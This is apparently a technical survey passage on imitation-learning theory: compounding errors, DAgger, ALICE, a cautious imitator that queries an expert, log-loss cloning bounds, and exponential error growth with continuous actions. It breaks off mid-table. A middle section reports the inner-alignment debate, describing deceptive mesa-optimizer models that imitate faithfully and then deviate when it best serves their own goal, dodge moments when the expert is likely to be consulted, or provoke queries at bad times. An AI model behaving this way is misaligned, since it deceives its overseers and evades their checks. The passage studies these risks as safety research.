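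The choice of moments can matter even with a live expert. In a small simulated test, a drone had to fly through a forest where the expert sometimes passed a tree on the left and sometimes on the right. Trained with DAgger, the drone learned the average of the two and flew into the tree. It got through when trained with Swamy and colleagues' moment-based version, which rewarded swerving in either direction. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) later developed this live-expert approach into a provably efficient algorithm. The algorithm trains one step at a time, as forward training does, and requires a model that can represent the expert's cost-to-go but not necessarily the expert's policy.

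The bounds in the table assume that the learner knows the expert's moments exactly, but a finite set of demonstrations gives only estimates. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) shows how errors in these estimates can mislead a learner. Suppose that the expert's action leads to one of two states with equal probability, but that by chance 55 of 100 demonstrations end up in the second. To reproduce the 55 percent, the learner may choose a different action from the one it saw the expert take. If the car then stays in the same state for the rest of the run, the learner loses about 0.05T, whereas cloning would copy the expert's action and lose nothing.

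In general, plain moment matching has a worst-case gap of order T√(|S|/n), while cloning has one of order |S|T²/n, the square of that. Ignoring constants, matching therefore has the better guarantee when both gaps are above 1, and cloning when both are below 1. This fits the earlier experiments of Xu and colleagues, in which cloning fell behind GAIL only when demonstrations were few.

Replay estimation combines the strengths of both methods. The learner runs the cloned policy many times in a simulator and keeps the parts of these runs where it is confident of the expert's action. It uses these parts to estimate the expert's moments more precisely, and uses the original demonstrations for the rest. The method has the same guarantee as Mimic-MD but also works with continuous states. It substantially improved the learned policies on several simulated control tasks.

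### Easy, hard and in between

The minimax bounds depend on the number of demonstrations and assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. In 2021, Spencer and colleagues instead asked how well a learner can do with unlimited data if its model may be too simple to match the expert. They divided imitation problems into three regimes.

In the easy regime, where the problem is realizable, cloning with enough data drives ε to zero and recovers the expert's policy. This is consistent with the lower bound of |S|T²/n, which also goes to zero as n grows.

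In the hard regime, the problem is misspecified, so some error is unavoidable. Those errors lead the learner to states that the expert never visits and that no number of demonstrations can cover. Cloning can lose T²ε here, and Spencer and colleagues argue that only a live expert can prevent this.

The regime in between, called Goldilocks, is also misspecified, but the expert occasionally visits every state that the learner reaches. The density ratio C measures this overlap as the largest factor by which the learner visits any state more often than the expert does. If a driver is outside the lane in 1 percent of recorded steps and the learned policy is outside in 10 percent, C is 10.

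No state is more than C times as frequent for the learner as for the expert, so the learner's error on the states it visits is at most Cε. Cloning's performance gap is therefore at most uTCε, or T²ε if that is smaller. With u = 1 and T = 100, a C of 10 lowers the bound from 10,000ε to 1,000ε.

A simulator can remove the factor C without querying the expert again. Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), which runs the current policy in the simulator to see which states it visits. One version then weights each recorded example by the estimated density ratio in that state, retrains, and repeats. In the lane example, recordings from outside the lane would count ten times as much. If a model cannot be accurate everywhere, this weighting makes it more accurate in the states the policy visits.

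The performance gap is at most uT(ε + γ), where ε is now the error on the reweighted examples and γ is the error in estimating the ratios. As with DAgger, this ε can be larger than cloning's. When some ratios are very large, the method depends on a few examples, so Spencer and colleagues suggest shrinking extreme weights in practice.

On the standard benchmarks, however, cloning left almost no room for improvement. The table gives average scores for an expert and for a policy cloned from 25 of the expert's runs. Higher (or less negative) scores are better.

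| Task | Expert | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 |
| Hopper | 3,554 | 3,258 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,487 | 4,605 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 |

Cloning fell well short only on Ant, where even the expert's scores varied widely. Earlier papers had reported much weaker results for cloning on such tasks, but it did reasonably well when Spencer and colleagues repeated some of those experiments with better optimisation and different models.

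These results are good evidence that the benchmarks belong to the easy regime, but they do not show that compounding is rare on real roads. The experts were neural networks trained in the same simulators, and their policies were easy for another network to represent. Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real applications fall in the Goldilocks regime, but they did not measure density ratios in any of them. They recommend new benchmarks in which the learner's model is simpler than the expert's and the demonstrations still include enough recoveries to learn from.

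## Imitation in an environment that never restarts

Until 2021, theorems about imitation assumed that the learner gets many separate runs. A car that ends one run in a ditch starts the next back on the road, so a mistake can ruin only one run. DAgger also depends on restarts, because its early policies make real mistakes that later policies learn from. A learner in an environment that never restarts doesn't get a new run after a mistake. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved the first guarantees for this case, and a debate followed over whether they had also solved a problem in AI safety.

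### One unbroken run

If a run has no end, T grows without limit, and so does the bound T²ε. Cohen and colleagues let the environment and the expert respond to everything that has happened so far, so the state is the whole history and never repeats. A learner that can only copy the expert in familiar states would have no basis for choosing an action after one step.

An accurate simulator would make separate runs possible again, but some environments are too hard to simulate. Cohen and colleagues give the example of imitating a sales representative who emails potential clients. A relationship with a real client cannot start over, and no simulation could account for everything clients need.

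The learner generalises from old situations to new ones using a set of models, each a complete policy that the expert might be following. The set can be infinite as long as one can list its members, as with all computer programs that pick an action in linear time. The set must include the expert's true policy. Each model has a starting weight, and these weights add up to 1. The true model's starting weight is w.

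### The cautious imitator

At each step, the learner does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α, which is a small number, and the learner never keeps more than 1/α models.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives to that action. The learner takes the action itself with this probability.
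3. These probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the kept models disagree. With the remaining probability, q, the learner queries the expert, who picks the action.
4. After a query, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the expert's choice, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Without a query, the weights stay the same.

Handing control to the expert when models disagree resembles the earlier method of stopping when validators disagree, except that the expert picks a single action and the learner then continues.

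Suppose a driver is approaching a yellow light and the learner has two models of the driver, each with a weight of 0.5. Model A is true.

| | Brake | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Learner acts by itself | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Learner queries (q = 0.3) and the driver picks | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Total for the learner | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The learner drives through the light 13 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the driver. An equal mixture of the two models would do so 25 percent of the time.

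A's weight rises to 0.6 if the driver brakes after a query and falls to 0.2 if the driver continues. Braking is much more common, so on average the queries raise A's weight. With α = 0.01, the learner drops B after about 20 queries, which takes nearly 70 yellow lights. It then follows A exactly and never queries again.

An unlucky series of answers could make the learner drop A instead. It would then follow B, driving through yellow lights four times as often as the driver, and would never query again, so it could not discover the mistake. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of ever dropping the true model is at most α/w, which is 2 percent here. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, which the designer has to estimate.

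### How often the learner queries

Let qₜ be the probability of a query at step t, and let a be the number of possible actions. The bound on queries is

expected value of (q₁³ + q₂³ + q₃³ + …) ≤ K, where K = a(24/w + 12)/α³.

If the learner saw every action of the expert, the squares of the disagreement between kept models would have a finite sum. The cubes appear because the learner sees the expert act only when it queries, which adds a third factor of q.

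If the sum of cubes is finite, queries become rare but may never stop. For example, if qₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, yet the learner would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and keep querying forever. In general, the expected number of queries in T steps is at most K^(1/3) T^(2/3), so the share of steps with a query shrinks towards zero.

The bound is loose. In the yellow-light example, K is 120 million, while the true sum is about 2. K also grows quickly as the true model becomes harder to describe. If each extra bit of program length halves a program's weight, and the designer lowers α in proportion to w, one more bit makes K about 16 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and do not know whether a better proof could remove it.

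Cohen and colleagues' test went far better than the bound suggests. The expert is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. A client leaves once the evidence is 100 to 1 that the recommendations follow the wrong probabilities. The learner ran 20 times for 32,768 steps with α = 10⁻¹⁴. It queried the agent an average of 487 times for about 12,300 requests, and no client left. If the models start with equal weights, K is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The test was easy, though, because the models were designed to include the true policy.

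### How much likelier an event can become

While the learner keeps the true model, the lowest probability that any of its models gives an action cannot exceed the expert's own probability of taking it. Querying the expert adds q times the expert's probability. The learner therefore takes any action with at most (1 + q) times the expert's probability. In the yellow-light example, the learner's probability was 13 percent and the expert's was 10 percent.

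Over T steps, any particular course of events is at most

(1 + q₁)(1 + q₂) … (1 + q_T)

times as likely as it would be with the expert in control. For ten yellow lights with q = 0.3, the factor is 1.3¹⁰, or about 14. This requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever took it.

If the expert would never take some action, the true model gives it zero probability, so the learner never takes that action while it keeps the true model. An event that is impossible under the expert therefore has probability at most α/w under the learner.

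The guarantee is much weaker for an event that is merely unlikely. Let p be its probability under the expert, and let p̂ be the probability that it happens under the learner while the learner still keeps the true model. The product above gives no fixed ratio between the two, because the event may itself be one in which queries go on for unusually long. Cohen and colleagues' proof gives

p̂ × exp[−(KT²/p̂)^(1/3)] ≤ p.

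As p shrinks towards zero, the resulting limit on p̂ does too, but only about as fast as KT²/(log 1/p)³. For 100 yellow lights, the limit falls below 1 only if p is less than about 10^(−4,600). The theorem shows that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely, but with these constants it gives no useful limit for an event with a one-in-a-billion chance.

### Rare disasters and expected cost

A bound on expected mistakes, such as DAgger's, allows disasters that this guarantee would exclude. It counts driving off a cliff the same as turning slightly late, so a limit of one wrong action per hundred runs on average still permits one drive off a cliff per hundred runs. Giving the cliff a higher cost helps only to a limited extent, because the earlier theorems cap the cost of each step at 1.

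Cohen and colleagues argue against any such cap. Raising an event's probability from 1 to 2 percent adds about as much expected harm as raising an equally harmful event's probability from one in a billion to 1 percent, because both increases are about one percentage point. They think the second increase should worry people far more, because humans tend to keep the chance of truly devastating events well below 1 percent. If the expert never lets something happen, the reason may be arbitrarily good.

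### The debate over inner alignment

Cohen announced the result in February 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, under the title *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure a trained model pursues the goal it was trained for. Researchers worry that training could produce a mesa-optimizer, a model that plans towards a goal of its own. Such a model might imitate the expert perfectly for a long time, then make one false prediction when doing so would most advance its goal.

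Some of the learner's models of the expert could be of this kind. Cohen argues that they have little effect while the learner keeps the true model. A false model can make the learner less likely to act by itself, and so cause it to query the expert, but it cannot make the learner more likely to choose a harmful action unaided.

Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", first objected that Cohen had assumed away the problem of inner alignment by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Rohin Shah answered that the Bayesian reasoner is the training process, which selects among models that may have goals of their own. Hubinger accepted this and became more enthusiastic about the work, but still thought most of the danger came from the ways real training differs from Bayesian reasoning.

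One difference is the computation required. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski pointed out that comparing 100 models makes a system 100 times slower. If only one model in 10,000 is safe, the system would need to compare about 10,000 models. Models trained in similar ways may also share the same faults, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are safe. Vlad Mikulik raised this concern as well.

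Cohen accepted the point about shared errors and claimed to have a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. In reply to Demski, Cohen argued that getting several different models out of one neural network might be tractable, and that the best place to look for a practical solution is near a theoretical one. Demski replied that other researchers had thought hard about this approach and concluded it was fruitless.

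The guarantee also depends on the true policy being among the models the learner considers. Cohen thought this more plausible for imitation than for modelling the whole world, since the learner can be bigger than the person it imitates. Demski disagreed, arguing that even if a brain had only 100 neurons with ten settings each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible brains to consider.

The 2022 paper concedes that a model of a real expert will always be somewhat wrong. If every model is imperfect, which ones survive can depend on luck. In Demski's example, a harmless model of a woman named Sally accurately predicts her opinions about flowers, while a harmful one accurately predicts her opinions about butter. If butter becomes important in Sally's life for a while, the harmless model may lose so much weight that the learner drops it. Cohen replied that there should also be a harmless model that is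 accurate about butter, so the outcome still depends on the total weight of each kind. This holds only if the search is broad enough to find both, and Cohen acknowledged having no practical method that reliably does so.

Even if the true model is in the set, the learner might discard it. Koen Holtman gave the example of ten billion equally weighted models that have all agreed so far. With α = 0.0001, the learner keeps only 10,000 of them. The true model is almost certainly not among these, and they could all turn harmful together. Cohen suggested choosing a smaller α, but that raises the bound on the number of queries.

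Paul Christiano argued that many queries may be unavoidable. In his example, there are N equally likely models, one of them true, and N decisions. On one decision, every false model recommends the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, all the models except one false one recommend the right action. The learner always sees one model disagreeing with the rest and cannot tell which side is right, so it has to query on every decision. The number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano expected w to be far too small for this to be practical.

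Cohen conceded that the worst case was at least this bad and that the proven bound was worse, but called the example "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world. Cohen argued that early on, each observation should rule out a large share of the false models, so the number of queries would grow only with log(1/w). Later, many harmful models would act at the same important moments, and one query could expose them together. Christiano answered that competent harmful models would avoid acting when a query was likely.

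Vanessa Kosoy sketched a different rule for models that predict a single action with certainty. Suppose harmful models have a combined weight of at most m. The learner acts by itself only when the models that predict an action outweigh the rest by more than m, or when all the models agree. The number of queries is then roughly log(1/m) + m/w. Christiano agreed that this solved the problem for deterministic experts if m/w is small, but thought the ratio could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen expected harmful models to have less weight than honest ones because they must both predict the expert and compute when to deviate, which makes them more complex. Neither side had a proof about the ratio.

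Demski thought the most serious problem was that harmful models influence when queries happen. A self-driving car might ask for help in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre, for example. Cohen suggested giving a driver in a simulator a few seconds' warning, and argued that a harmful model can cause only one query before its wrong prediction eliminates it. That is true of a model that is certain of its prediction, but a model that is only slightly wrong can interfere repeatedly. Model B at the yellow light causes about 20 queries before the learner drops it.

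An imitator cannot do much better than its expert, so some researchers propose iterated distillation and amplification. A person works with the help of copies of the current model, a new model learns to imitate this assisted person, and the process repeats. Adam Shimi raised the problem of drift, in which small deviations in each round could add up. Kosoy did not consider this fatal, because more rounds are like a longer run and a more cautious α can compensate with limited drawbacks. Cohen thought that the bounds for successive rounds could be combined but "would definitely grow". For instance, with the same α and w in each round, the bound on the chance of ever dropping the true model rises from α/w for one round to 10α/w for ten.

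Cohen continued to defend imitation as a relatively safe way to build advanced AI. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a very capable imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and explain where they think each goes wrong. The six include earlier arguments by Christiano and by Hubinger and colleagues.

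## Guarantees that do not grow with the horizon

In 2024, Foster and colleagues proved that behavioral cloning can often avoid a worst-case performance gap that grows as T². By 2022, theorists seemed to have settled that a learner with only demonstrations faced this growth, and that it generally needed a simulator or a live expert to do better. The 2024 result is for cloning with log loss, a standard way to train classifiers and language models. If the policy is the same at every step and the total reward of a run has a fixed range, their bound on the gap is the same for 100 steps as for 1,500.

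### The range of the total reward

Earlier theorems allow a loss of up to 1 at every step, so the total loss can grow with the length of the run even if no mistake led to another. To separate this effect from compounding errors, Foster and colleagues assume that the total reward of any run lies between 0 and R. The performance gap, which is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's, therefore cannot exceed R.

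Rewards are sparse if R stays constant as runs get longer. A drive that earns 1 for reaching its destination and 0 otherwise has R = 1, whether it takes a minute or an hour. Rewards are dense if every step can earn up to 1, so R = T.

### Log loss

The log loss at one step is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's recorded action. It is 0 when p is 1, 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and infinite when p is 0. Training picks the policy with the lowest total log loss over all steps of all demonstrations.

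The probability of a whole recorded run is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the states that follow. The environment's probabilities are the same for every policy, and adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the policy with the lowest log loss makes the recorded runs most probable. Training therefore estimates the distribution of whole runs, although it handles one step at a time and requires no knowledge of the environment's dynamics.

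The earlier car, which errs at 1 percent of steps, would reproduce all 100 of the expert's actions with probability 0.37. For 1,500 actions, the probability is about three in ten million. A mistake can do more harm over a longer run, but a longer run also provides more evidence against the policy during training.

### Hellinger distance

Foster and colleagues measure how far the learner's distribution of runs is from the expert's by the squared Hellinger distance, D². If a run has probability p under the learner and q under the expert, then

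D² = sum over all possible runs of (√p − √q)².

D² is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no run in common. The earlier road images were split 80 and 20 percent in training and 60 and 40 percent in use, which gives a D² of 0.049 and a total variation distance of 0.2.

Let Π be the set of candidate policies, |Π| their number, and δ the accepted chance that the demonstrations are misleading. If the expert's policy is in Π, a short argument limits D²:

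1. Take a candidate at squared distance D² from the expert. For one demonstration, divide its probability under the candidate by its probability under the expert, and take the square root. On average, the result is 1 − D²/2.
2. The demonstrations are independent, so the product of these square roots over n demonstrations averages (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2).
3. The candidate can match or beat the expert's policy in training only if this product is at least 1. The chance of that is at most the product's average.
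4. Adding up the chances for all candidates at least this far away gives at most |Π|e^(−nD²/2). This equals δ when D² = 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Except with probability δ, the trained policy therefore has

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The horizon does not appear because each of the n samples is a whole run.

### Any disagreement within a run

To turn this distance into a performance gap, suppose one policy drives the car while the other outputs an action in each state without affecting the car. Let q now be the probability that their actions differ at least once in the run.

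1. The probability q is the same whichever policy drives. In a run where both pick the same action at every step, the states and actions are the same either way, and so is the probability of that run with that agreement. The total probability of complete agreement is therefore the same, and so is the probability of any disagreement.
2. The gap is at most Rq. Runs with complete agreement earn the same reward for both policies, and a run with a disagreement can lose at most R.
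3. If the expert is deterministic, q is at most D². A run in which the learner departs from the expert has probability zero under the expert, so it adds its full probability to D². Foster and colleagues use a looser version, q ≤ 4D².

Combining these steps gives their theorem for a deterministic expert. With probability at least 1 − δ,

performance gap ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

Suppose R = 1, δ = 0.05, and there are 1,000 demonstrations and a million candidate policies. The bound is 8 × 17.5/1,000, or about 0.14, at any horizon. If the reward is 1 for reaching a destination, the learner succeeds at most 14 percentage points less often than the expert. With a million times as many candidates, the bound rises only to 0.25. With the tighter constant in step 3, the bound for a million candidates would be about 0.034.

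The guarantee depends on the symmetry in step 1. The car that errs at 1 percent of steps and never returns to its lane has an error rate of 0.01 on the expert's states and 0.37 on the states it reaches itself. But the share of runs with at least one disagreement is 63 percent in both cases.

### Where the older argument lost a factor of T

Syed and Schapire also counted runs with any disagreement in their proof, but they bounded the fraction of such runs by Tε, so their result again depends on the horizon.

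The usual argument for a quadratic dependence on the horizon combined two bounds. With n demonstrations, ε is at most of order log(|Π|/δ)/n, and the gap is at most RTε. Neither bound can be improved by itself, but no policy attains both at once.

Suppose that T = 100, that each step can earn 1, and that the learner disagrees with the expert in 1 percent of runs. If it is wrong at every step of those runs, ε is 0.01 and the average loss is 1, or Tε. If it instead makes a single mistake at the first step that loses all of the run's reward, ε is only 0.0001, but the average loss is still 1, which is now T²ε. The older argument gives a bound of T²ε in both cases, which is 100 in the first.

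One can also estimate whole-run disagreement before deployment by checking how often the policy departs from the expert at least once in a held-out run. If a deterministic policy matches a deterministic expert throughout 300 such runs, then with 95 percent confidence q is below 1 percent and the gap is below 0.01R. The test is strict, because a policy that errs once in 10,000 decisions departs from the expert in 14 percent of 1,500-step runs, even if every error is harmless.

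### Policies that share parameters across steps

The bound still depends on log|Π|, which can grow with the horizon T. A learner that fits a separate policy for each step chooses among all combinations of these policies, which makes log|Π| about T times as large. If the policy instead uses the same parameters at every step, as when a single neural network drives the whole route, log|Π| need not grow with T.

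The table gives the order of the gap for a deterministic expert with 50 states, two actions, 100 steps and 100,000 demonstrations, leaving out constants and δ.

| Rewards | Same policy at every step | Effect of doubling T | Separate policy for each step | Effect of doubling T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse (R = 1) | 0.00035 | None | 0.035 | × 2 |
| Dense (R = T) | 0.035 | × 2 | 3.5 | × 4 |

Rajaraman and colleagues proved their lower bound for the quadratic case, so the old and new results agree. They obtained linear growth for linear policies with shared parameters by minimising whole-run disagreement on the demonstrations. Foster and colleagues extended this to any finite set of policies and to a loss function that engineers already use.

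Neural networks have too many possible settings for the bound to give useful numbers. A tiny network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ settings, so with R = 1 the bound falls below 1 only after about 177,000 demonstrations. The theorem is more useful for showing how the amount of data required changes with the horizon than for predicting how many demonstrations a network needs.

### Experts who act at random

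If the expert acts at random, whole-run disagreement is no longer a useful measure, because even a perfect copy will often pick a different action. The learner has to match the expert's probabilities, and small errors in them are harder to detect.

Suppose the expert always turns left and the learner does so 99 percent of the time. The total variation distance and D² are then both about 0.01. If the expert turns left half the time and the learner 51 percent of the time, the total variation distance is still 0.01, but D² is only 0.0001. Ruling out the second error takes about a hundred times as much data as ruling out the first.

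For a random expert, Foster and colleagues prove a bound of order

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R log n · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the expected reward. Each step contributes the squared difference between the expected reward after the chosen action and its average over the actions the expert might have chosen. σ² is the sum of these squares over a run, averaged over many runs. A random choice to pass a tree on the left or the right adds nothing if both ways are equally good. For a deterministic expert σ² is zero, which brings back the faster rate of 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

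Since σ² is at most R², the bound is still independent of the horizon when rewards are sparse. With dense rewards, the gap can be of order T/√n even if the policy shares parameters. The number of demonstrations must then grow in proportion to T² to keep the gap constant.

No algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. In the example that proves this, the expert chooses left or right at the start of every block of K steps, with probabilities slightly away from one half. The choice determines whether every step in the block earns a reward of 1 or 0, but the learner doesn't know which direction earns the reward, so it has to match the expert's frequencies. The demonstrations contain nT/K such choices, enough to estimate the frequency to within about √(K/(nT)). Over T steps, this error can lower the learner's total reward by about √(KT/n).

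With T = 100 and n = 10,000, the loss is of order 1 if one choice determines the outcome of the whole run, and of order 0.1 if each choice affects only one step. Quadratic data requirements therefore come from random choices with long-lasting effects. If no single choice can raise or lower the expected reward by more than a constant, a number of demonstrations proportional to T is enough.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved a rate close to 1/n for random experts, but it holds only on average over possible sets of demonstrations, because gains from some sets cancel losses from others. Foster and colleagues show that any one set has a substantial chance of producing a shortfall of order 1/√n.

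### What a live expert can add

When policies share parameters and the expert is deterministic, there are some sets of candidate policies for which a live expert cannot improve the bound. Foster and colleagues prove this with a two-state problem. In driving terms, the car starts on a rare road with probability 1/(56n) and otherwise on an ordinary road, and it stays on the same road for the whole run. The two possible experts act identically on the ordinary road but differently on the rare one, where each step that copies the true expert earns a reward of 1.

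The chance that n training runs include the rare road is less than 2 percent. A learner that hasn't seen it can only guess which expert is right, and a wrong guess adds T to the loss whenever the rare road appears. The expected loss is therefore of order T/n. A live expert doesn't help, because the learner's actions cannot take the learner to the rare road. Knowing the dynamics doesn't help either. Each mistake adds only 1 to the loss, so the recoverability u is as small as one could reasonably hope for. A similar bound, weaker by at most a logarithmic factor, holds if we count only the runs in which the learner consults the expert.

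A live expert can still help when each step has a separate policy. Foster and colleagues prove that a log-loss version of DAgger then has a gap of order u log|Π|/n, up to logarithmic factors, compared with R log|Π|/n for cloning. In the table's worst case, with u = 1, this reduces the figure from 3.5 to 0.035. But they note that nearly all practical work on imitation shares parameters across steps. In that setting, DAgger's bound is of order uT log|Π|/n, which is no better than cloning's unless u is well below 1.

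The lower bound doesn't rule out gains on particular problems. Suppose the two-road example also has a side road that neither expert would take, but where they would act differently from each other. A learner that deliberately drives there can identify the expert within a few runs and lose nothing afterwards. Cloning cannot do this, and neither can DAgger, because DAgger only tries actions that some candidate policy would take.

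The comparison also depends on how one counts the expert's work. Foster and colleagues count runs, each with up to T labels. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* counts single labels, and has the expert label one random state from each of the learner's runs. With N labels, its bound on the gap is of order uT log|Π|/N, compared with RT log|Π|/N for cloning from N recorded steps. The interactive method has the better guarantee when C, the cost of a live label relative to a recorded one, is well below R/u. In tests on four simulated control tasks with 1,000 steps per run, it matched or beat cloning on several of them with half as many labels.

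### Experiments with longer runs

Foster and colleagues tested how the gap changes with the horizon in four environments. For each horizon, they recorded runs of a neural-network expert and trained a learner on them. The learner started from new random weights but had the same architecture as the expert, so it could in principle represent the expert exactly. They scaled the rewards to keep the expert's average total at or below 1, then compared the two policies on new runs.

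In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure earns rewards for moving forward without falling. The policy takes in 17 numbers that describe the figure and outputs six that control its joints. With the same number of demonstrations, the gap was about the same for horizons from 50 to 500 steps. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the policy receives the screen image and picks one of nine actions. Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 300 steps, and the gap shrank slightly as the horizon grew.

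Foster and colleagues suspect that longer runs helped because they contain more recorded actions. In the Walker2d experiment, the gap stayed the same for a given number of runs, so the 500-step task needed ten times as many recorded steps as the 50-step task. This supports a guarantee based on the number of demonstrations, but it does not show that longer tasks can be learned with the same total amount of data.

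The results for text were less clear. A small GPT-2 model learned to complete strings of three kinds of brackets by closing every open bracket in the right order. The expert was a model of the same size that Foster and colleagues had trained on valid strings. A completion earned 1 if valid and 0 otherwise. With the same number of demonstrations, the gap grew as the required completion became longer. Foster and colleagues nevertheless describe performance in text generation as "largely independent" of the horizon in their introduction.

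Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to the difficulty of the task, because longer strings require a more complex policy and therefore a larger log|Π|. They measured complexity roughly by multiplying together the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices, and the logarithm of this product rose with the horizon. In a fourth environment, where a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles, both the measure and the gap rose only mildly. This pattern fits the theory, but the measure is indirect and nobody held complexity fixed while varying string length, so compounding errors may have caused part of the growth.

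The experiments also provide little evidence that log loss itself improves performance. Training on squared error worked about as well in Walker2d and the lane-changing task. It failed in BeamRider, which Foster and colleagues attribute to numerical problems or poor settings. Log loss was more useful for monitoring one Walker2d training run. Its value on held-out demonstrations closely tracked the policy's reward, while policies with nearly the same held-out squared error earned quite different rewards.

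### What the guarantee assumes

The expert's policy has to be among the candidates. Foster and colleagues show that a small departure from this is harmless if some candidate still gives the expert's whole runs a high probability, but this is hard to achieve over long runs. A candidate that gives each of the expert's actions a probability of 0.999 adds about 0.01 to the log loss of a 10-step run and about 1 to that of a 1,000-step run, which is enough to make the bound useless.

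Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that if the best candidate is at squared Hellinger distance D² from the expert, log-loss cloning can produce a policy whose squared distance is of order TD², even with unlimited data. A modified log loss can keep the growth close to this rate in general, but no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can do better in the worst case, even with the losses used with a live expert. An estimator that compares whole distributions of runs removes the growth, but it requires solving a minimax problem that Rohatgi and colleagues consider impractical.

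Training also has to come close to the lowest possible log loss. If the total loss per run exceeds that minimum, the bound grows by about R times the excess, with no extra factor of T. But a fixed excess at every step adds up to T times as much over a run, so imperfect training can make the bound depend on the horizon again. Log loss is not needed if every candidate policy is deterministic and the learner finds one that matches all the demonstrations, because counting disagreements then gives a guarantee of the same order.

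The demonstrations must also record the actions the expert intended. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, prove that if random errors corrupt the recorded actions, the number of demonstrations needed to match the error-free expert can grow exponentially with the horizon. Finally, the whole-run argument requires the learner to have a nonzero chance of picking exactly the same action as the expert. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* points out that this chance is usually zero for continuous actions such as steering angles, so the bound guarantees nothing for them.

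## Exponential error growth with continuous actions

By the end of 2024, the worst known error growth for imitation from demonstrations was quadratic in the horizon. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor commands, even in systems where small disturbances die out on their own.

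### Approximate actions

Suppose an expert's steering angle changes gradually with the car's position in its lane. A learner with n recorded positions can copy the angle from the nearest one and be wrong by only about 1/n, but its angle will almost never equal the expert's exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for functions of this kind, the average error can shrink as 1/n while the probability of disagreeing with the expert stays at 1.

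With a disagreement probability ε of 1, the bound T²ε becomes T². This is as useless here as the whole-run bound of Foster and colleagues. Rounding the angle to a whole degree makes exact agreement possible again, but the rounding error can grow exponentially.

For continuous actions, ε therefore has to be redefined. From here on, it is the average distance between the learner's action and the expert's on the expert's states, so Tε is the total distance over a run.

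### Stable and unstable systems

The harm from a small error depends on how the system responds to it. Let dₜ be the distance between the learner's state and the expert's at step t. Two simple possibilities are

dₜ₊₁ = ½dₜ  and  dₜ₊₁ = 2dₜ.

After ten steps, an error of 1 cm has shrunk to a hundredth of a millimetre in the first system and grown to more than 10 metres in the second.

A system is exponentially stable if the difference between two runs is at most Bκᵗ times its original size after t steps, where κ is less than 1. The constant B is at least 1, so the difference may grow before it shrinks. If the learner adds a new error of size e at every step, the total deviation is at most Be/(1 − κ), however long the run. With B = 1 and κ = ½, that limit is 2e.

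In control theory, a system is open-loop stable if the differences between two runs fade when both receive the same actions, fixed in advance. It is closed-loop stable under a policy if the differences fade when the policy chooses each action based on the current state. A marble in a bowl is open-loop stable, but a broom balanced on a hand is stable only in closed loop. An expert who keeps a system stable in closed loop can recover from mistakes, so stability plays the role that a small recoverability u plays in the earlier theorems.

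The demonstrations show only that the expert keeps the system stable. If the learned policy also kept it stable, its performance gap would be at most a constant times Tε.

### Two systems that look the same

The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues concerns tasks that seem easy. The system is open-loop stable, and also closed-loop stable under the expert. The expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that its actions change gradually with the state. With n demonstrations, a learner can bring its total error on the expert's states down to some small value Tε. But if the learned policy is smooth too, and any randomness in it is the same in every state, then in the worst case its performance gap is at least of order

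1.05ᵀ × Tε,

up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If ε shrinks as 1/n, lengthening a task by 100 steps can therefore require 130 times as many demonstrations.

The theorem holds however the learner uses its data, so it covers behavioral cloning as well as methods that are given the cost function. But it assumes that the learner isn't given the dynamics and can't experiment.

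The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations. Each system's state is two numbers, x and y, and the policy can add something to both at every step. The table shows one set of values that fits the construction.

| | Next state without control | Next state under its own expert |
|---|---|---|
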